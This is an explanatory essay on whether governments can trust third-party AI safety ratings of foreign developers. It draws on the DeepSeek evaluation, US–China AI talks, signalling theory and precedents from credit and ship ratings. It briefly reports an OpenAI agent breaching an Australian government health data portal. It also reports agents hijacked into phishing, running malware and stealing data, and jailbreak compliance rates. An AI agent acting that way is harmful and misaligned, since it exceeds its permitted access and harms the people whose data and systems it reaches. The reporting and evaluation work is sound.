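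Developers can also voluntarily report how they identify risks, test models and secure their data under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD collects the reports, and at least 20 developers had published one by the time Bengio and colleagues wrote. Officials in any country can read them, which isn't true of most filings under the EU's code. But the companies write the reports themselves, the reports vary widely, and nobody grades them, so an official who wants to compare two companies has to do much of a rater's work herself.

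### Making the index more useful to regulators

The Future of Life Institute wants feedback from regulators to make its index more usable. The index currently draws on governments' work more than governments visibly use the index. Three of its ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company takes part in the EU code, the G7 reporting process and the Seoul commitments. The institute also says that the index's domains echo principles in the EU code and the G7 process.

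Regulators are familiar with the index but don't always learn anything new from it. For example, the EU AI Office already knows who has signed its code, so it learns nothing from an indicator that gives a company credit for signing. It might learn more from the companies' answers to the institute's survey.

A regulator also usually has to give reasons for its decisions. SaferAI's ratings are easier to use for this because it publishes a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 scores. The institute publishes its evidence in similar detail but doesn't show how that evidence led to a particular grade. Regulators who send feedback could reasonably ask the institute to resume publishing exact domain scores and to briefly explain each grade. That would help an agency decide what to ask a company, even if it never cited the grade.

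Some agencies may prefer an index that stays out of official decisions. If a C+ could win a company a government contract, companies would have a strong reason to dispute their grades and have lawyers help write their survey answers. The institute might then receive less candid information.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The clearest case of one state judging another state's developer is the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published on 30 September 2025, which didn't involve a rating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the evaluation.

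That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of foreign AI systems. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models came out ahead in performance, cost, security and adoption.

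BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports the security results, which are the most relevant to a foreign government. When CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, those running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. When testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

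A gap of 86 percentage points is too large to dismiss as noise. Other governments can check it because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. OpenAI also publishes the weights of gpt-oss, so if CAISI included that model in the jailbreak tests, open weights alone can't explain the gap.

Other findings had less to do with safety. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. These figures would interest a trade official, but they don't show whether a model is safe. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Chinese official testers have their own political concerns, and CAICT has warned about sensitive content in DeepSeek's reasoning. A government in a third country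 may not share either side's political concerns.

The American government also had an interest in the result. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that relying on these models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 2025). The evaluation called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). CAISI may have tested the models well, but a Chinese official would have an obvious reason to discount its conclusions.

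Even if every figure is right, the evaluation doesn't rate how DeepSeek manages risk or show whether it ran similar tests before release. DeepSeek may have known that its model complied with almost every jailbroken request and accepted the risk, or its testing may have been too poor to reveal the problem. A foreign government could help improve poor testing by sharing a test, but that wouldn't address a decision to accept the risk.

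The evaluation also doesn't cover who at DeepSeek can stop a release or what the company does when somebody reports a flaw. An official would have to go back to the index for that information, and the index had little evidence on DeepSeek.

The index and the evaluation can also give conflicting impressions of a developer's safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged DeepSeek to fix its weakness against jailbreaks, so CAISI's result shouldn't have surprised readers of the index. But in December, a little over two months after CAISI published, DeepSeek's grade for current harms rose from a D to a D+. The institute had meanwhile dropped Cisco's jailbreak test from the index. A foreign official who followed only the grade would have thought DeepSeek's models were becoming slightly safer, just after American officials had reported that they were very easy to misuse.

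### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, the US and Chinese governments also held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the chairs. Both chairs were economic officials, and the agenda covered tariffs as well as AI.

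Later that month, during President Xi's state visit, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement didn't use that name and referred to exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits" (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*).

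Xinhua's announcement doesn't mention outside ratings, and neither do Bessent's remarks of 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Future of Life Institute examines similar testing when it grades companies on risk assessment. The delegations could use the institute's evidence as a list of the tests each company has published, without accepting its grades.

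Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Safety ratings of companies are poorly suited to checking such a promise, even a written one, because it concerns how armies use AI.

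The incident channel would give each government information about particular dangerous events, which no annual or half-yearly rating can provide. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He argues that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

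The same article mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have helped Australia, and most countries that use foreign models are in the same position. Australian officials would have needed their own arrangement with the American government or OpenAI.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. Triolo adds that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

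UDN reported that the next round of the US–China AI dialogue was due on 27 November. In a Caixin opinion piece on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they take this up, each government will need a way to tell whether a company in the other country has met those requirements.

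## Whether a government could rely on such ratings

An official can't directly observe whether a foreign developer is competent, so she has to look for signals. A signal is an observable fact that should change her belief because it is more likely if the company is competent than if it isn't. Safety grades, press releases and auditors' reports can all be signals. Economists and political scientists have studied why some signals are more credible than others.

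### Cheap statements

Almost every developer would like foreign governments to think it is careful, whether or not it is. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. The sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under certain assumptions, the receiver does better when their preferences are more alike.

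Suppose a company's competence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The government wants the true figure, and the company wants the government to believe a figure 10 points higher. The company can't credibly announce an exact number, because the government knows it would exaggerate. It can credibly convey only whether it is above or below 30, and the government then guesses the middle of that range, 15 or 65. A company at 29 would like the government to believe 39. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so the company admits to being in the lower range. A company at 31 would like the government to believe 41, which is closer to 65, so it claims the upper range. If companies wanted to seem 25 or more points better than they are, the government would learn nothing from their statements.

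A sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can't convey anything useful (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024). A developer and a foreign government are somewhere between these extremes. Neither wants a model to help start an epidemic, so a developer's warning about a danger to both countries may be quite believable. But a developer that wants to sell its models abroad has the same reason to call itself competent whether or not it is, so a government should give such claims very little weight.

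### Costly and checkable signals

A costly signal can be more persuasive, but only if it costs an incompetent company more than a competent one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed this with an employer who can't tell which applicants are productive. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it doesn't make anyone more productive.

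Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5, or 0.5, so he skips it and takes 1. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75, or 1.25, so she gets it. The employer can then tell the two apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. With a lower requirement everyone would get the education, and with a higher one nobody would. If education cost everyone the same, both kinds of worker would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

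Writing a safety policy probably costs a careless company about as much as it costs a careful one, since either can hire somebody to draft it. But a careless company has more reason to refuse to let outsiders attack its model before release and publish what they find, because it is more likely to face an embarrassing report and a delayed launch. A large donation to safety research may cost far more than a policy or outside testing, but a rich, careless company can afford it as easily as a rich, careful one.

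In Spence's model, raising the education requirement from 1.2 units to 1.8 makes the productive workers worse off without giving the employer any more information. A rater could likewise burden careful companies needlessly by demanding months of outside testing when a few weeks would deter the careless ones. Spence also points out that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and not another. For example, a company that readily lets outsiders test its model may still protect its weights badly.

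The employer in the model eventually finds out how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about education. A government gets much less feedback. Severe AI accidents are rare, and it could take years to learn whether highly rated companies are better at preventing them.

Checking a statement is another way to make it believable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which companies can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose three companies with competence of 90, 60 and 30 all stay silent, and observers assume that each is average, at 60. The best company gains by proving that it is a 90. Observers then assume that the other two average 45, so the middle company gains by proving that it is a 60, and observers can infer that the last is a 30.

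This reasoning would justify giving a silent company a failing grade, but it assumes that disclosure has few drawbacks and that everyone knows the company could have disclosed. Silence from a Chinese developer that may report only to the authorities is therefore weaker evidence of incompetence than silence from a company under strong pressure to publish.

### What a rater can add

If a government can't rely on a company's own claims, an independent rater won't necessarily solve the problem, because the company may mislead the rater too. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003), a study of mediators between hostile states, explains that a state that would bluff to its opponent about its willingness to fight would also bluff to a mediator whom the opponent trusts. Similarly, if foreign governments believed the Future of Life Institute's grades, companies would have more reason to exaggerate in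 its survey. A rater therefore needs some way of learning about a company besides asking it.

Kydd mentions outside research and intelligence as sources of information for mediators. Apart from the survey answers, SaferAI and the institute use public documents, which any government can read. The two organizations save officials a great deal of work and may understand the documents better than officials do, but they mostly contribute expertise rather than new information.

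A rater with more information may still not share it. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied intermediaries that find out how good something is and then choose what to tell buyers. In a class of cases, a monopoly intermediary does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. Competition between intermediaries can lead to full disclosure.

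A certificate from CAICT, the Chinese ministry's research institute, would show a foreign government that a company had passed its tests, but perhaps not by how much. Lizzeri's model fits SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute poorly, because it concerns intermediaries that profit from what they know, while nonprofits may publish details for other reasons. His result about competition still gives governments a reason not to let a single rater monopolize the field.

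Certification can also improve the quality it measures. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* that a certifier gives sellers more incentive to make good products, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers had full information. Ratings might therefore make a developer safer, but only if customers or governments respond to them.

### How far a grade should change an official's mind

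We can measure the strength of a signal by comparing how often competent and incompetent developers send it. Suppose a rater who reads documents gives a good grade to 80% of competent developers and 50% of incompetent ones. A good grade is then 1.6 times as likely for a competent developer. An official who started with even odds that a developer was competent should move to odds of 1.6 to 1 after seeing a good grade, which is a probability of 1.6/2.6, or 62%.

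Suppose that an auditor who can inspect internal records passes 80% of competent developers and 10% of incompetent ones. A competent developer is then eight times as likely to pass as an incompetent one, so a pass should raise the official's probability that the developer is competent from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%. Nobody has measured these percentages for real raters or auditors, so the figures are only illustrative.

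| Evidence | Chance if the company is competent | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Probability of competence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grade based on documents | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Poor grade based on documents | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Passed audit | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Failed audit | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

An official's initial view of a developer matters as much as the evidence. If she thinks a rival state's developer is 20% likely to be competent, a good grade should raise that to 29% and a passed audit to 67%. Neither would be enough if her ministry wants to be 80% sure of a developer's competence before using its model. If she starts at 75%, a good grade would raise the figure to 83%, which is enough. A document-based rating could therefore settle a decision that was already close, but it would rarely settle one between states that distrust each other.

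Several weak ratings can together provide strong evidence. If five raters each had a ratio of 1.6 and made their mistakes independently, their combined ratio would be about 10, slightly better than the audit's. But the existing raters share much of their evidence, so their combined ratio would be lower.

Incompetent companies can make a document-based grade less informative by learning what raters look for. If 70% of them earned a good grade with consultants' help, the ratio would fall to 80/70, or about 1.1, and the grade would raise the official's probability to only 53%. SaferAI's help for G42 shows how this could start, although it doesn't show that G42 is incompetent.

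Competent companies that disclose little also lower the ratio, because they may get poor grades. If only 60% of competent companies got a good grade, compared with 50% of incompetent ones, the ratio would be 1.2. Disagreements among reviewers and outdated evidence lower it too, because they raise or lower some companies' grades for reasons unrelated to competence. A broad grade may also be weak evidence on a narrow question, such as whether thieves could copy the model.

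All of these problems can affect audits too. If a company could choose and pay a lenient auditor who passed 40% of incompetent companies, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2, and a pass would raise the official's probability to only 67%.

### The rater's nationality

Officials in Beijing and Washington may suspect each other's raters of favouring domestic companies, but that doesn't mean they should ignore those raters. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model of political advice to foreign policy and argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

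Suppose a rater gives good grades to 90% of competent companies in its own country and 80% of incompetent ones. A good grade then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and should raise a foreign official's probability that a company is competent from 50% to 53%. A poor grade is stronger evidence. It goes to 10% of competent companies and 20% of incompetent ones, a ratio of 0.5, so it should lower the probability from 50% to 33%. For a rater known to be hostile, a good grade would be the stronger evidence. If it gave good grades to 40% of competent companies and 10% of incompetent ones, a good grade should raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

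Kydd applied similar reasoning to mediation. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's generals that Britain would fight. He was right, but they didn't believe him. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had a reason to give this warning even if it were false. In 1999, when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, Russian officials told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd thinks he believed the Russians because they were on his side, though he notes that another scholar doubts both Russia's alignment with Serbia and the importance of the threat.

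By this reasoning, the Chinese government should find Concordia AI's low risk scores for the GPT and Claude families more convincing than similar reassurance from the Future of Life Institute. The US government should give more weight to Concordia's finding that biological risks had risen sharply for Tencent's Hunyuan models than to its finding that risks from other Chinese models had fallen.

The Future of Life Institute's ratings are harder to interpret because an official might suspect the institute of two biases. As an American group, it might favour American companies, which would make its criticism of OpenAI more persuasive in Beijing. But it also campaigns for AI regulation, so an official might expect it to criticise every developer. An American official could suspect both biases in the F that the institute gave DeepSeek, and should discount that grade accordingly. She might learn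 more from the good results it reported for Alibaba's and Z.ai's models on public safety tests, since neither bias explains them.

A rater from a neutral country wouldn't necessarily be more credible. In Kydd's model, a mediator who cares only about preventing war has an incentive to tell each side that the other will fight, even if this is false, because both might then make concessions. A rater who cared mainly about cooperation between China and the United States might similarly be tempted to call both countries' developers competent.

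The comparison with Kydd's mediators is limited because they make claims about a state's willingness to fight, which nobody can easily test in advance. But an American laboratory can repeat Concordia's tests on any Chinese model whose weights are public, and if it gets the same results, Concordia's motives hardly matter. Those motives matter much more when Concordia judges a company's plans or internal culture.

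Officials might also use the argument about bias to justify reading only what they like. Calvert shows that, in certain reasonable circumstances, a rational decision maker should seek out advice that supports what she already believes. If officials in both capitals did this, each government could become more confident about its own developers and more suspicious of the other's, even if both reasoned well from the advice they received.

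### When a poor grade does harm

A poor grade can worsen relations between governments. Under the illustrative figures above, a good grade raises the official's estimate of the probability that a developer is competent by 12 percentage points, but a poor one lowers it by 21. If she concludes that a rival country's developer may lose control of its models, she could offer help or share a warning. But she could also tell her minister that the rival is reckless and that their own companies should get ahead of the rival's.

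Often the grade wouldn't justify such alarm. Suppose that 60% of incompetent Chinese developers and 40% of competent ones publish no dangerous-capability tests, the competent ones because their government hasn't asked them to. An official who thought a developer 50% likely to be competent should lower that to 40% after seeing it get an F for publishing no tests. A headline that a Chinese company had failed its safety assessment would probably alarm readers much more than that drop warrants.

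A government that wants to protect its own industry could use a low grade from the Future of Life Institute's index as an excuse to ban a foreign model from public offices or restrict trade with its developer. It could leave out the institute's warning that ratings of Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment. The developer might then refuse to answer the next survey, which would leave the institute with even less evidence and might lower the grade further.

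Raters can't prevent this by inflating grades, because their praise would then be worthless. They could say more clearly whether a poor grade means that a company failed a test or only that nobody knows whether it ran one. A hostile government could still ignore the distinction, but a third country deciding whether to join a ban would have better information than the letter grade alone.

### Credit ratings in financial rules

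Credit ratings show what can happen when governments rely on private raters by law. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating estimates how likely the borrower is to repay it. *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, by a commissioner of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the business to John Moody, who began selling information about railroad bonds in 1909. Investors paid for ratings at first, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers whose bonds they rated.

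An agency that depends on issuers' fees has an incentive to rate them generously. According to the commissioner, investors such as banks and insurers may also want inflated ratings, which let them buy riskier bonds that pay more while holding less capital against losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies understated the risks of complex securities. When the agencies suddenly downgraded these securities, investors no longer knew what their assets were worth, which contributed to a global panic.

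There are two main explanations for why the mistakes did so much damage. *Ratings Reform* (2011) emphasises the agencies' incentives. They shared an oligopoly, depended on issuers for their fees and were almost immune from lawsuits, so they had too little reason to be accurate. White (2010), in *Markets*, focuses more on the regulators, who had required financial institutions to use the major agencies' judgments. This made three agencies central to the bond market and virtually guaranteed that their mistakes would have serious consequences.

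Both explanations are plausible, but issuers had been paying for ratings for more than three decades before the crisis, so their fees can't be the full explanation. The two explanations also have different lessons for AI. The Future of Life Institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it grades, so it avoids the agencies' best-known conflict of interest. But if many governments bought only from companies graded C+ or better, an honest mistake by its panel could affect all of them at once.

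In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. The SEC replaced them in its rules for companies that sell securities (SEC, 2011) and removed them from certain other rules (SEC, 2013). The SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023) took them out of a rule against market manipulation, thirteen years after Congress acted. Lizarraga (2023), an SEC commissioner, supported the 2023 change and recalled that the government had at times relied on highly misleading ratings.

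For some bonds, the new rule uses the issuer's probability of default, calculated with a credit risk model that can draw on a long history of defaults. AI regulators have no comparable history of severe accidents, so if a government wrote safety grades into its rules and the grades proved unreliable, it would find them even harder to replace.

### Ship inspectors

Private ship inspection is probably the closest precedent for a state relying on raters to judge something from another state. A classification society inspects ships and certifies that they meet its technical standards. In 1760, the first one grew out of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London, where insurers wanted to know which ships were sound. Today the shipowner usually chooses the society and pays it.

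Insurers and governments still rely on these certificates. The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, has to make sure the ship meets international safety rules, and many flag states authorise classification societies to do the inspections for them. A distant coastal state then has to hope that both the flag state and the society did their jobs, even though a shipowner who finds one society too strict can look for another.

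In December 1999 the oil tanker *Erika* broke in two off the coast of Brittany and spilled roughly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was registered in Malta, and the Italian classification society RINA had certified it. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others of pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. France suffered the damage although it had not chosen the inspector, and a country might likewise be harmed by a foreign AI model that somebody else had certified.

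States kept using private inspectors after this. European countries had already agreed in 1982 to coordinate their own checks on foreign ships in their ports, and Canada later joined them. These countries can detain dangerous ships, and they publish inspection results for each flag state and classification society. Ships certified by societies with weaker records are likely to be inspected more often. A society's mistakes therefore count against it, and port officials don't have to take its certificates on trust.

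Governments could copy part of this arrangement by testing a sample of the foreign models on sale in their countries and comparing the results with each rater's grades. They would soon learn which raters had overlooked weak safeguards. But unlike a port inspector, who can walk through the engine room, a government that tests a model through an API can't see how the developer guards the weights or uses its models internally.

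### The nuclear and health indexes

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit funded largely by philanthropy, faced a problem similar to the AI raters' when it decided to grade states on how well they protect nuclear material. States keep the details secret, for good reason. NTI published its first Nuclear Security Index in January 2012 with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business. They ranked 32 countries that held at least a kilogram of material usable in weapons, using public information such as laws and treaty memberships. NTI also let governments check the data about them.

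The index recommended specific steps that governments could take without revealing any secrets, such as ratifying an amendment to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material. It could not show how well guards did their jobs at a particular site. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The United States had detailed security rules, but reading them would not have shown that intruders could get past the guards.

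AI raters could use NTI's approach to ask whether a company has rules for protecting model weights, and let the company correct mistakes before publication. They would still need someone to test whether the protections work in practice.

NTI later worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit on the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' preparations for epidemics. Foundations including the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy paid for it. The first edition, in October 2019, ranked the United States first of 195 countries, with a score of 83.5 out of 100. In February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the country was prepared. The United States later reported more than a million deaths from the disease, more than any other country.

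The publishers had warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40. The United States had also scored very low on access to healthcare, but its first place overall was easier to quote than these warnings. The index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories and plans, and could not show how well its leaders would use them.

The index's scores may have been informative on average but badly misleading about the country in first place. Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, reported in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths once they adjusted for age and under-reporting. The adjustments matter because deaths also depended on how old a country's population was, and poorer countries often failed to count many of theirs.

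Anthropic ranks first among AI developers, but its C+ grade is more informative to an official than its rank, because a company can rank first in a badly prepared industry. Even an A wouldn't show how Anthropic's managers would act in an emergency.

### Changes that would make ratings more usable

Giving raters access to evidence that companies don't publish would probably help most, because it could move a rating closer to the audit in the worked example. METR's work on internal models shows that leading companies sometimes allow this. The rater would have to choose which records to open to get the full benefit, since a company that chose them could hide its mistakes. The company might worry about leaks, and its home government might forbid it to show security details to foreigners. A rater that needs the company's permission to return next year also has a reason to be lenient.

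If a rater relies on confidential documents, foreign governments would also have to trust its account of records they couldn't see. Two governments could partly solve this by agreeing on a short list of factual questions, such as whether outsiders tested the final version of a model before its release. An auditor in the company's home country could then inspect the records and publish only the answers. This would protect most secrets, but the answers would contain little detail, and the other government might suspect the auditor of covering for a national champion.

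Raters from several states could reduce that suspicion. If a Chinese expert and an American expert both inspected a developer, each government could hear from someone it considered to be on its side. Yi Zeng's place on the Future of Life Institute's panel is a small step towards this, but Beijing can't learn which grades he gave. A joint team would be more useful if its members could publish separate opinions, because otherwise they might agree only on vague conclusions. Security agencies would probably object to giving a rival's experts access to unreleased models, so such teams might have to start with public models and published tests.

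The institute could help officials more quickly by publishing the highest and lowest grades in each domain to show how far its reviewers disagree. If a domain had only a few reviewers, readers might guess who gave the lowest grade, and reviewers who work with the companies might then become less frank. The institute could publish ranges only for domains that enough people had graded, but officials would then have no ranges for the others.

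Raters could also follow the AI Pluralism Index and show how much of each score depends on missing evidence. Companies might then prefer an "unknown" to a poor grade and publish less. A rater could limit this by grading openness separately, so that companies would still lose marks for silence but it wouldn't count as proof of bad practice.

Stable funding matters because governments can't plan around a rating that might disappear. One person maintained AI Lab Watch's scores without funding, then stopped updating them. A foundation could promise money for ten years, but its donors may have strong views about AI. A government could pay for the ratings, but foreign officials would then wonder whether it had influenced the grades.

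A compulsory fee on all developers, paid into a common fund, would avoid the credit agencies' mistake of letting each company choose and pay its own rater. But only a state could compel payment, and companies abroad might refuse. Funding from several states would be more acceptable to foreign governments, but any of those states could threaten to withdraw its money after one of its own companies received a bad grade.

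Somebody would also have to check the raters. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the staff reports that follow its yearly examinations of credit rating agencies, most recently in April 2026. An equivalent body for AI could check whether raters follow their own methods, disclose who pays them and correct their errors. Small nonprofit raters would have to spend time and money on these checks. If one government ran the body, that government could pressure raters who criticised its companies, so foreign officials might trust the body less than they would trust a rater that publishes its evidence for them to check.
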